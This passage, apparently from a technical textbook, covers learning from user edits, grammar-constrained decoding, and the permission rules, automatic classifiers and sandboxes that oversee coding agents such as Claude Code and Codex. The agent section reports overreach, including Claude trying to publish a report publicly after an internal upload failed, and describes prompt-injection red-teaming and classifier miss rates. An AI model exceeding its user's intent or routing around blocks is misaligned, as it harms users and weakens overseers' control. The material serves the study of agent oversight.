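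Even when single correct answers are enough to learn from, the learner may need many more of them than full sets of correct answers. With up to $\ell$ correct answers per question, reaching an error rate of $\varepsilon$ can take on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{\ell}$ single answers, compared with about $1/\varepsilon$ full sets. For three correct answers and a 10% error rate, that is roughly 1,000 compared with 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

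An edit is better than a correct answer alone because it also shows what the user did with the draft. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, study a similar setting, in which the learner sees a correct answer and is told whether its own was wrong. They count how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best available hypothesis when none fits perfectly. This excess grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, but it can grow in proportion to the number of rounds if the learner isn't told whether its answer was wrong, even with only three hypotheses. Learners that see the full set of correct answers can sometimes keep the excess below a fixed number.

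Pour and colleagues leave out feedback that only marks an answer right or wrong, because they consider it very weak. A learner may have to try one wrong answer after another, which is tolerable when choosing among three sign-offs but hopeless when choosing among all possible emails. Approvals and corrections therefore complement each other, since a correction supplies a usable text and an approval can show that a text the user would never have written is also fine.

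Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that imitation by maximum likelihood, the standard approach, can fail on new questions even when every example is correct. Suppose "Thanks" is the only acceptable sign-off and every example uses it. The examples are still consistent with "Cheers" being acceptable too, so a model that only fits them could write "Cheers" in the next email.

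Their alternative keeps a weight for every hypothesis about which answers are correct. For each possible answer, the learner adds up the weights of the hypotheses that accept it, then gives the answer with the highest total. After seeing a correct answer, it sets the weight of every hypothesis that rejects that answer to zero, and doubles the weight of those that accept it but reject the learner's own answer. The total weight never rises, while each mistake doubles the weight of the true hypothesis. With 1,024 hypotheses, the learner can therefore make at most 10 mistakes, since $2^{10}=1{,}024$. It needs no feedback on its own answers, but it has to track every hypothesis separately, which would be impractical for all the hypotheses a large neural network could represent.

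Offering two drafts instead of one can help when the examples are imperfect. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, consider a demonstrator who picks the right one of two answers only slightly more than half of the time. A learner that must commit to one answer needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples to detect this small bias, but a learner that may return two can offer both. In their model, allowing two or more answers reduces the worst-case number of examples to the order of $1/\varepsilon$, though somebody still has to choose the better draft.

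### Effort, tolerance and personal style

Editing takes more work than approving. *Beemo* (2024), a collection of model-written texts edited by experts, paid its editors about $20 an hour and recommended changing 20% to 40% of each text. Editors could skip texts that needed no changes or too many. Ordinary users can skip drafts too. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live trials, clinicians used few of the drafts, almost always had to edit them before sending, and did not consistently save time. If people discard the worst drafts without editing them, a model trained only on edits won't learn what was wrong with those drafts.

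Text that a user leaves alone is ambiguous, as is a supervisor's silence while a robot works. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* describes a physician who kept the first paragraph of a draft word for word and personalised the second. The physician may have liked the first paragraph or just thought it wasn't worth changing. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants rarely asked the AI for another suggestion because the first was usually "good enough", and made small edits instead. Few edits can therefore mean that the user settled for the draft. CIPHER treats a nearly unedited draft as confirming the preference it had guessed, so a draft that the user only tolerated can reinforce a wrong guess.

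Edits also mix corrections of general faults with personal taste. The writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study agreed on seven kinds of fault in model-written text, including clichés and unnecessary exposition, and removing these probably helps most readers. Ana's "Could you" may suit only Ana, or only her emails to Sam. If a developer trains a model to imitate edits pooled from many users, the model may learn to apply the most frequent editors' habits to everyone.

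Recording more than the final text reduces this risk. *Promptile* (2026), a tool that suggests reusable fragments of a user's earlier prompts, records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises each one. When a user often rejects a fragment in one kind of situation, the tool ranks it lower there but can still suggest it elsewhere.

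## Text generation limited to permitted tokens

A user's edit corrects a response after the model has finished it, but a designer can also restrict the text while the model is writing it. This helps when another program has to read the text. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software draws one according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. Here the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

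*Grammar-constrained decoding* is action masking applied to tokens. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which texts are valid, such as the rules of a programming language or of JSON, a common data format. After each token, a parser (a program that checks text against a grammar) lists the tokens that can still lead to valid output. The rest get probability zero, and the software rescales the remainder. If $h$ is the text so far, $A(h)$ the permitted set and $\pi$ the model's own probabilities, a permitted token $v$ gets

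$$q(v|h)=\frac{\pi(v|h)}{\alpha(h)},\qquad \alpha(h)=\sum_{v'\in A(h)}\pi(v'|h).$$

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls $\alpha$, the total probability that the model gives to permitted tokens, the *feasible mass*. If it is 0.2, masking makes each permitted token five times as likely.

Listing the permitted tokens is difficult because a model's tokens don't line up with the units of the grammar. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, illustrate this with a grammar of two kinds of unit, an "a" followed by "b"s and an "a" followed by "c"s, which must alternate, starting with the first kind. If the model begins with the token "aba", it has completed one unit and started the next, so only "c" can follow. Their tool works out in advance which units each token could produce from each position,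 then takes 5 to 32 milliseconds per token to find the permitted set. They also found that some existing tools masked valid tokens by mistake, so a programming error alone can make a mask over-conservative.

### How a correct permitted set can distort the output

Suppose an output can begin with token a or token b, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The model completes a valid output 90% of the time after a, but only 10% of the time after b. Without a mask, 45% of outputs are valid and begin with a, 5% are valid and begin with b, and the other half are invalid, so 90% of the valid outputs begin with a.

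Masking changes this proportion. Both tokens are permitted, because each can lead to valid output, so the model is still equally likely to draw either one first. The mask then forces every output that began with b to end validly, so half of the final outputs begin with b.

The masked probability of a complete valid output $y$ with $T$ tokens shows where the distortion comes from:

$$q(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_T}.$$

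Masking divides the 45% by 0.9 and the 5% by 0.1, so both become 50%. It most increases the probability of the outputs that the model was least likely to finish in a valid way.

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that a masked step matches the model's own valid outputs only if every permitted token is equally likely to lead to a valid ending. Otherwise, the correct probability of a token is proportional to

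$$\pi(v|h)\,s(hv),$$

where $s(hv)$ is the probability that the model, left alone, would finish validly after adding $v$. In the example, this gives $0.5\times0.9$ for a and $0.5\times0.1$ for b. Computing $s$ exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is impractical for a real model.

The distortion can be large even if the model assigns every string the same probability. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string starting with 1. The model should write 00000 in one of every 17 valid outputs, but under a mask it does so half of the time.

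*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) gives an example from programming. A model has to complete a call to a function that computes the rank of a matrix. Its first choice, `matrix_rank`, has a probability of 57% but no longer exists in the installed version of the library. Its second choice, `linalg.matrix_rank`, has 19% and does exist. The mask permits the token "matrix" because other functions have names that start with it. Once the model has written "matrix_", the mask forbids "rank", and the most likely remaining token is "power". The mask thus raises the probability of `matrix_power`, a function that does something else, from 0.2% to 57.7%.

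A designer can avoid the distortion by letting the model write freely, discarding any invalid output and starting again from the beginning. This is an allow/deny check on the whole text. For the staircase robot, drawing again after a refusal gave the same probabilities as masking. For text, this is true only if the model redraws just the last token. If it restarts the whole output, 90% of the accepted outputs begin with "a", which is the correct share. Restarting takes two drafts on average in this example, but under a strict grammar valid outputs may be so rare that the model would need thousands.

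### Low feasible mass and dictated text

Reddy and colleagues use $\log(1/\alpha)$ to measure how far a mask overrides the model at one step. In base 2, this is 1 bit when the feasible mass $\alpha$ is 0.5 and about 10 bits when it is 0.001. The amounts add up over an output.

Permitted tokens often have a very low total probability at the start of structured output. Suppose the format is `{"answer": "..."}`. Everything except the answer is fixed, so at most steps the permitted set contains only one token, and the mask determines the next token just as the set {stop} determined the robot's move. A model that would have begun with "The answer is" may have given the opening brace a probability close to zero.

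Dictating the opening text harms the output differently from the distortion between a and b. Every valid output starts with the same dictated text, so masking those steps divides all their probabilities by the same amount and doesn't change their relative probabilities. But the model predicts each token from the text before it, which is now text it would hardly ever have written. It must also give its answer immediately. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, the problem is to solve $3(2x-1)=81$ for $x$. The masked model answered 27, the value of the intermediate step $2x-1$, instead of 14.

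Their remedy is *draft-conditioned constrained decoding*. The model first writes a draft without restrictions, then generates the final output under the mask with the draft added to its prompt. In the example, the model answered 14 with near certainty. The feasible mass is high in the second step because the model is mostly copying an answer into a format, and a smaller model can often do this step.

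### What masking costs in accuracy

Reddy and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The two columns without a mask include correct answers even if they are not in the required format.

| Model size | Plain prompt, no mask | Prompt asks for format, no mask | Same prompt, mask | Draft first, then mask |
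|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

With the same prompt, adding the mask lowered accuracy by 9 to 28 percentage points. Drafting first recovered 6 to 23 points, though the 7B and 14B models still did much worse than without a mask. Across four benchmarks and all six models, drafting first raised average accuracy under the mask from 32.9% to 43.5%.

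Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss to low feasible mass. But the format they illustrate has room only for the final answer, so the mask probably also stopped the models from writing out their reasoning. Without the mask, a model could reason first and still get credit. When they counted only correct answers in the required format, the mask made little difference on MATH500. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 47.0% with prompting alone and from 6.0% to 47.6% with the mask, and no model's two scores differed by more than 3.4 points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the largest model scored 86.4% with the mask and 91.1% without it. On a set of logic problems, the models scored 15% to 23% with the mask and at most 1% without it, because they rarely wrote a valid formula on their own.

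Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, kept the reasoning the same in both conditions. Six models reasoned freely about what the last letters of four names spell, and a larger model then wrote down each final answer, with or without a mask that permitted only answers of exactly four letters. The mask raised accuracy for all six models, by 2.8 to 5.8 points. Restricting the answers in this way helped more consistently than enforcing the format. Four of the six models did worse when they had to reason inside a JSON field, which suggests that where a model reasons matters more than the mask.

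Nguyen and colleagues also prove that a mask cannot make a correct answer less likely, provided that the mask permits the answer and the prompt and reasoning stay the same. The formula for $q(y)$ divides the probability of each valid output by the feasible mass, which is never greater than 1, so the division cannot lower that probability.

Masking can improve accuracy and still severely distort the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs. Suppose that, in the example with a and b, an output is correct if it is valid and begins with a. The model is correct 45% of the time without a mask and 50% of the time with one. If masking preserved the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs, the model would be correct 90% of the time.

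### Backtracking, learned corrections and training under the mask

Li and colleagues try to recover those preferences by letting the model backtrack. When the mask forbids tokens that hold much of the model's probability for the next step, their method, AdapTrack, recalculates the probabilities of earlier tokens. In the matrix example, the probability of "matrix" falls from 60.46% to 0.55%, so AdapTrack keeps that token with a probability of $0.55/60.46$, or about 0.9%, and otherwise replaces it, often with the beginning of `linalg`. In the example with a and b, it would keep an initial b only 18% of the time, and 90% of the final outputs would begin with a.

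The method helps most when the answer a model is most likely to give has become invalid. Li and colleagues asked models to call 419 old functions from the TensorFlow library, which have longer names in the new version. DeepSeek Coder, with 6.7 billion parameters, produced the right name 6.0% of the time without a mask, 11.0% with one and 50.6% with backtracking. On general programming problems, backtracking improved on masking by at most 5 points on the first attempt. Two of the four models did better on one of those benchmarks without any mask, which Li and colleagues attribute to limitations of the program that computes the permitted set.

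Backtracking repeats its work for every output. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to estimate $s$, the chance of a valid ending. They collect 1,000 unrestricted outputs for a grammar and label every step by whether the finished output was valid. The small model learns to predict this label from the parser's state and the candidate token. During generation, the software multiplies each permitted token's probability by the prediction and rescales the results to sum to 1. For a and b, the predictions should be close to 0.9 and 0.1.

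*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) changes the language model itself. For each input, the model generates three outputs under the mask, and beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and returns the most likely, supplies a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output by how likely it is given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from it. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The method needs no labelled answers because the scores come from the frozen copy. The scores use unmasked probabilities because, when the mask permits only one token, that token's masked probability is 1 however low its unmasked probability.

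These methods had different aims, so their results are not directly comparable. The second row of the table shows average KL divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ and are zero when the distributions are identical.

| Method | Test | Plain masking | With the method | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | Completing function calls in 1,000 real files, 7B model | 35.6% correct | 49.3% correct | About 20% to 60% more model calls in the 419-function test |
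| Learned correction | Difference from the model's own valid outputs, 14 grammars | 0.165 | 0.038 | One short training run per grammar |
| Training under the mask | Translating English into written sign-language glosses, 8B model | 61.1 (BLEU score) | 75.4 (BLEU score) | Reinforcement learning for each grammar |

The learned correction took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for plain masking and 16.6 for an earlier method that improves its estimates by repeated sampling. It came closer than masking to the model's own valid outputs on three of four database queries, but did worse on the fourth, which combined several tables. Özgü and colleagues measured only this closeness, not whether the outputs were correct more often.

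Training under the mask improved results by an average of 9.8 points over three tasks and three model sizes. But on one task, finding names in text, beam search with the untrained model did slightly better than the trained model at two sizes and clearly better at the third (85.7 compared with 78.7). Both parts of the score were also necessary. When Tuccio and colleagues rewarded only reconstructing the input, the largest model's result on that task fell from 75.2 before training to 59.7.

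Backtracking and the learned correction can at best reproduce the model's own valid outputs. They would not help much with the equation above, where the model answers 27 because it cannot reason first. Drafting first changes the text the model bases its answer on, and training changes which outputs the model is likely to produce, so both can help even when the original model's valid outputs are poor.

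### Masking compared with checking the finished program

None of these remedies can restore an output that the mask wrongly forbids. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) studies such a mask for TypeScript, a programming language whose compiler checks that a program uses each kind of data correctly. The mask applies the same checks while the model writes, but it supports only part of the language. For example, it rejects a function that refers to another function defined later in the file, although TypeScript allows this. If the model would otherwise write its program that way, it has to continue with code to which it assigns a low probability.

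They compared the mask with letting the model write freely and running the compiler on the finished program. Each model attempted each of 159 programming problems ten times. The table shows results for four of the six models at the lowest of three levels of randomness.

| Model | Passes tests, free | Passes tests, masked | Compiles, free | Compiles, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
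| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |

Three of these models produced fewer programs that compiled with the mask than without it, although the mask was meant to guarantee compilation. Masked programs often reached the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds before they were complete. Excluding those cases, only 0.69% of masked programs were invalid.

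The main problem was that the mask was incomplete. In separate experiments with syntax rules, Biagiola and colleagues varied how much of the language the mask permitted. A complete mask raised the share of programs that passed their tests by 2.5% for a 32B model and by up to 54% for a 2B model, while incomplete masks reduced it by up to 97%. Training the models on programs that the TypeScript mask accepts also narrowed the performance gap, because the models then ran out of time or tokens much less often.

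Checking the finished program also makes repair possible, since the designer can return the compiler's error message to the model and ask for a new version. For Qwen 2.5, only 1.9% of the freely written programs failed to compile, compared with 9.1% of the masked ones. A repair step could make the free programs even more reliable, but each failure would require an extra call to the model.

Masking takes extra time at every token, but how much depends heavily on the software. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), masked models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long on school mathematics problems and still produced fewer usable answers than models with an optimised prompt. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports a newer method that runs almost as fast as unmasked generation.

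Masking is most useful when the format is simple enough to describe completely and the model often gets it wrong. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), two small Llama models produced output in the required format 78.6% of the time, and masking raised this to 100%. It eliminated faults such as a number written as text or a missing field. It did not help when a model left out a call it had been asked to make, because the output could still match the format without that call.

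## Coding agents: permission prompts, rules and an automatic reviewer

A *coding agent* is a language model that works on a software project through *tool calls*, which are structured requests to run a command, edit a file or use an online service. It acts on the programmer's computer, where some mistakes are permanent. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, runs the model Claude in this way and checks its tool calls before they take effect. The built-in checks work by permission, because they can allow a call, block it or refer it to the user, but do not substitute a different one.

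Nobody can show Claude the whole set of permitted actions, because the number of possible commands is practically unlimited and the same command can be routine in one project and disastrous in another. Claude therefore discovers most of the set one proposal at a time. Whether each proposal is allowed depends on written rules, the user or, in *auto mode*, a classifier that takes the user's place.

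### Rules that match the text of a command

Users and their employers can write three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets matching calls run without a prompt, an ask rule always prompts the user, and a deny rule blocks the call. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow allow rule therefore cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. If a team denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service but allows the one that lists stored files, Claude Code still blocks the listing. This order is safe, but it means a hastily written deny rule can block harmless calls.

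A deny rule that names a whole tool removes that tool from Claude's options, which is action masking. A deny rule for particular commands leaves the tool available, and Claude gets no signal of the restriction until it proposes one of those commands.

These rules compare text, but different commands can often start the same program, so Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a command is not a security boundary around the program. Many restrictions also don't fit a text pattern. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security rules that people write for Claude in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions in plain language. An automatic classifier estimated that built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and human labels suggested that this was too high. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, which no permission pattern inspects.

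### How people answer prompts

In Manual mode, Claude Code shows the user most commands that no rule covers and waits for an answer. The user can approve the command once, approve it and stop future prompts for similar commands, or refuse it, optionally with a comment explaining why. The second option saves a new allow rule, which permanently enlarges the permitted set.

Programmers answer permission prompts in the middle of other work, and the text of a command may reveal little about its effects, whereas the people who blocked actions in the Atari experiments watched a slowed-down game for a visible catastrophe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. Actions were approved automatically in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. For example, a short command to run a script looks routine,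 but approving it authorises everything in the script.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a study of 16 people in which 13 used "Always Allow", a lasting approval, just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with an experimental system that could limit a lasting approval to a specific boundary.

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop reading prompts after answering too many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's own data on it. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks.

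The contrast doesn't prove that users are careless. Most of the commands were probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, so an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they think it is dangerous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust.

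Users' settings are stronger evidence that many have given up on reviewing commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own allow rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is practically equivalent because the program can run other commands. The share with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks.

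### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automatic reviewer as a research preview in March, and in August the company made it the default for new sessions on most plans. Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out the order of checks, apart from some exceptions:

1. The user's rules apply first, but Claude Code sets aside very broad allow rules, such as one for every Python program. Otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the classifier.
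2. Claude can read files and edit those in the project folder without review.
3. The classifier allows or blocks everything else.

The classifier is a second language model. It receives the user's messages, Claude's tool calls and the standing instructions, but not Claude's explanations or the results of most calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a persuasive argument from Claude might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and that a result might contain instructions from an attacker. Withholding this text makes the classifier harder to exploit but leaves it with less context. For example, if Claude cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether Claude found the job's number in a list or made it up.

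To save time, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no that errs toward blocking, then reasons at length only about the calls it flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on ordinary tool calls by its employees, on 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and on synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary calls blocked (10,000) | Real overreach missed (52) | Synthetic leaks missed (1,000) |
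|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

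Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 ordinary calls would have a $1-0.996^{200}\approx 55\%$ chance of at least one mistaken block if errors were independent. Auto mode therefore lets the session continue after a block. Claude receives a reason and looks for a safer route or asks the user. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

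This arrangement resembles the staircase robot that draws again after a refusal, because Claude's own preferences determine what it tries next. But a block doesn't always make clear whether the objection was to the method or the goal. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, some practitioners who had objected to the goal saw an agent's search for another route as overreach.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In unattended runs, Claude continues without the blocked action.

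The user can lift many blocks, but only by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and each approval normally covers one action. Under the stricter *hard denials*, Anthropic intends the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. Organisations can add their own hard denials. To go ahead with an action blocked by a hard denial, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

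The user can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier enforces it until the user lifts it. But the limit can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must always apply.

Whether to interrupt the user after a block is mostly Claude's decision. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a reviewer to make that decision itself, by choosing among *execute*, *ask* and *refuse*. They measure an over-ask rate, the share of safe actions on which the reviewer interrupts the user, and an under-ask rate, the share of doubtful actions that it executes without asking. If refusal is not the most likely answer, the reviewer compares

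$$q_E=\frac{p_E}{p_E+p_A}$$

with a threshold, where $p_E$ and $p_A$ are its probabilities for executing and asking. With $p_E=0.5$ and $p_A=0.4$, $q_E$ is about 0.56. The action runs if the threshold is 0.5, but the user gets a prompt if it is 0.7. Without special training, the language model DeepSeek-V3 over-asked only 3.7% of the time but under-asked more than 57% of the time, so a low number of prompts can be a sign of poor judgment.

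### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The full breakdown follows from Anthropic's totals:

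| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the testers had also reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so testers and classifier tended to miss the same ones.

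Testers also did worse in long sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is better evidence of fatigue than the 97% approval rate, because every command in the comparison was dangerous. But each tester saw only one such command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If testers who clicked quickly reached more prompts, part of the decline may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

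The study shows that people often approve obviously dangerous actions when they answer many prompts for a task they have little stake in. Programmers may read more carefully when their own files are at risk, but they may also be less careful when no one is evaluating them. Anthropic acknowledges in its earlier article that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

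The 89% figure may also overstate the classifier's performance. The vendor's software inserted a command that Claude had not chosen and that may have had little to do with the task. Since the classifier checks whether an action fits the user's request, such a command could be easier to catch than one Claude chose while trying to help. The 17% miss rate on real overreach is consistent with this, though it comes from an earlier test with only 52 cases.

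The study compared answers on dangerous commands only, so it could not measure false alarms, and an overseer that refused every command would have scored 100%. The 89% score is impressive only when considered with the 0.4% false-alarm rate, which Anthropic measured separately on its own employees' work.

### Red-team attacks and real sessions

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested the classifier again, partly on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

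A low miss rate offers less protection against repeated attempts. If each harmful attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be $1-0.93^3\approx 20\%$ over three attempts and 77% over twenty. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that blocks an action will probably block a similar one. Anthropic also warns that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

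The evidence from real use comes from sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, on accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded how much harm Claude had done without an explicit request. Among the flagged sessions, it identified production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many other sessions the system flagged. If each mode had 10 sessions with serious harm, but the system flagged 160 sessions in manual mode and 420 in auto mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%.

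People may also choose manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who usually relies on auto mode but checks each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm than auto mode sessions, however good the automatic reviewer is.

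Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions had at least one action blocked.

### The case for a sandbox

A *sandbox* restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. The operating system or other software outside the agent enforces these limits, so they apply however the agent words its command. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) argued that this makes a sandbox more trustworthy than an AI reviewer, which may give different answers to the same question.

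After the August study, Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode was better than constant prompts. But it still missed 11% of dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation that it resists attacks. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that an outside security researcher had got past auto mode in most trials.

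Anthropic replies that sandboxes are safe but take a lot of maintenance. Someone has to configure each new capability and make exceptions for tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer. A user who tires of this may switch off all protection. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%, but adds that this is secure only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

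A sandbox cannot check whether an action serves the user's purpose, so it may let Claude delete any file in the project folder, including one the user needs. A classifier can take the user's request into account, but it makes mistakes. It makes sense to use both, which Claude Code allows. The sandbox limits the damage from an action that the classifier wrongly allows, and the classifier can stop some harmful actions that the sandbox permits.

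### Approvals in OpenAI's Codex

A sandbox sets the first limits on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual settings let Codex read files, edit the project and run commands in its folder without asking. It has no network access and must request approval to go beyond these limits. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI removed an optional policy that made Codex ask before running any command outside a known-safe list.

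By default, the user answers these requests, but with Auto-review a separate agent does. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same.

| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, edits in the project folder, calls that a narrow allow rule covers | Anything the sandbox permits |
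| Reviewer's information | User's messages, tool calls, standing instructions | User's messages, tool calls and their results, the agent's visible messages |
| After repeated blocks | Manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Current turn stops after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

The Codex reviewer has more context than Claude Code's classifier, but it also reads text that an attacker or the agent may have written. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning.

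*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the division of labour with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280, leaving 720 that would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

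The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved, so it rarely interrupts them. But if those users were approving prompts without reading them, its agreement with them is not evidence of good judgment. It also blocked 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues found that users also set broad rules, and a sizable minority allowed every command that began with "python". They warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security, since red-teamers misled it into approving some commands and it never checks actions inside the sandbox.

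Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. But without any reviewer, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost nothing to prevent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate without a sandbox or a reviewer was 19.03%. The test is therefore better evidence of the models' own resistance than of the effect of Claude Code's classifier. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

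OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a setup, used internally, that combines the automatic reviewer with a required sandbox and a network policy. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. If routine actions need too many reviews, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox's limits first, for example by adding a folder that the agent may edit.

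### What a narrow sandbox costs

Fixed limits can also prevent an agent from finishing legitimate work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 12 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it. Each combination attempted 89 command-line tasks three times under each of three policies. The open policy gave the agent administrator rights and an unrestricted network. The second removed only the administrator rights. The strict policy also limited the network to a list of 205 domains, plus the agent's own provider, and made most of the file system read-only.

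Seven tasks were impossible under the strict policy because they required something that it forbade. The table shows what happened on the other 82.

| Outcome | Open | No administrator rights | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
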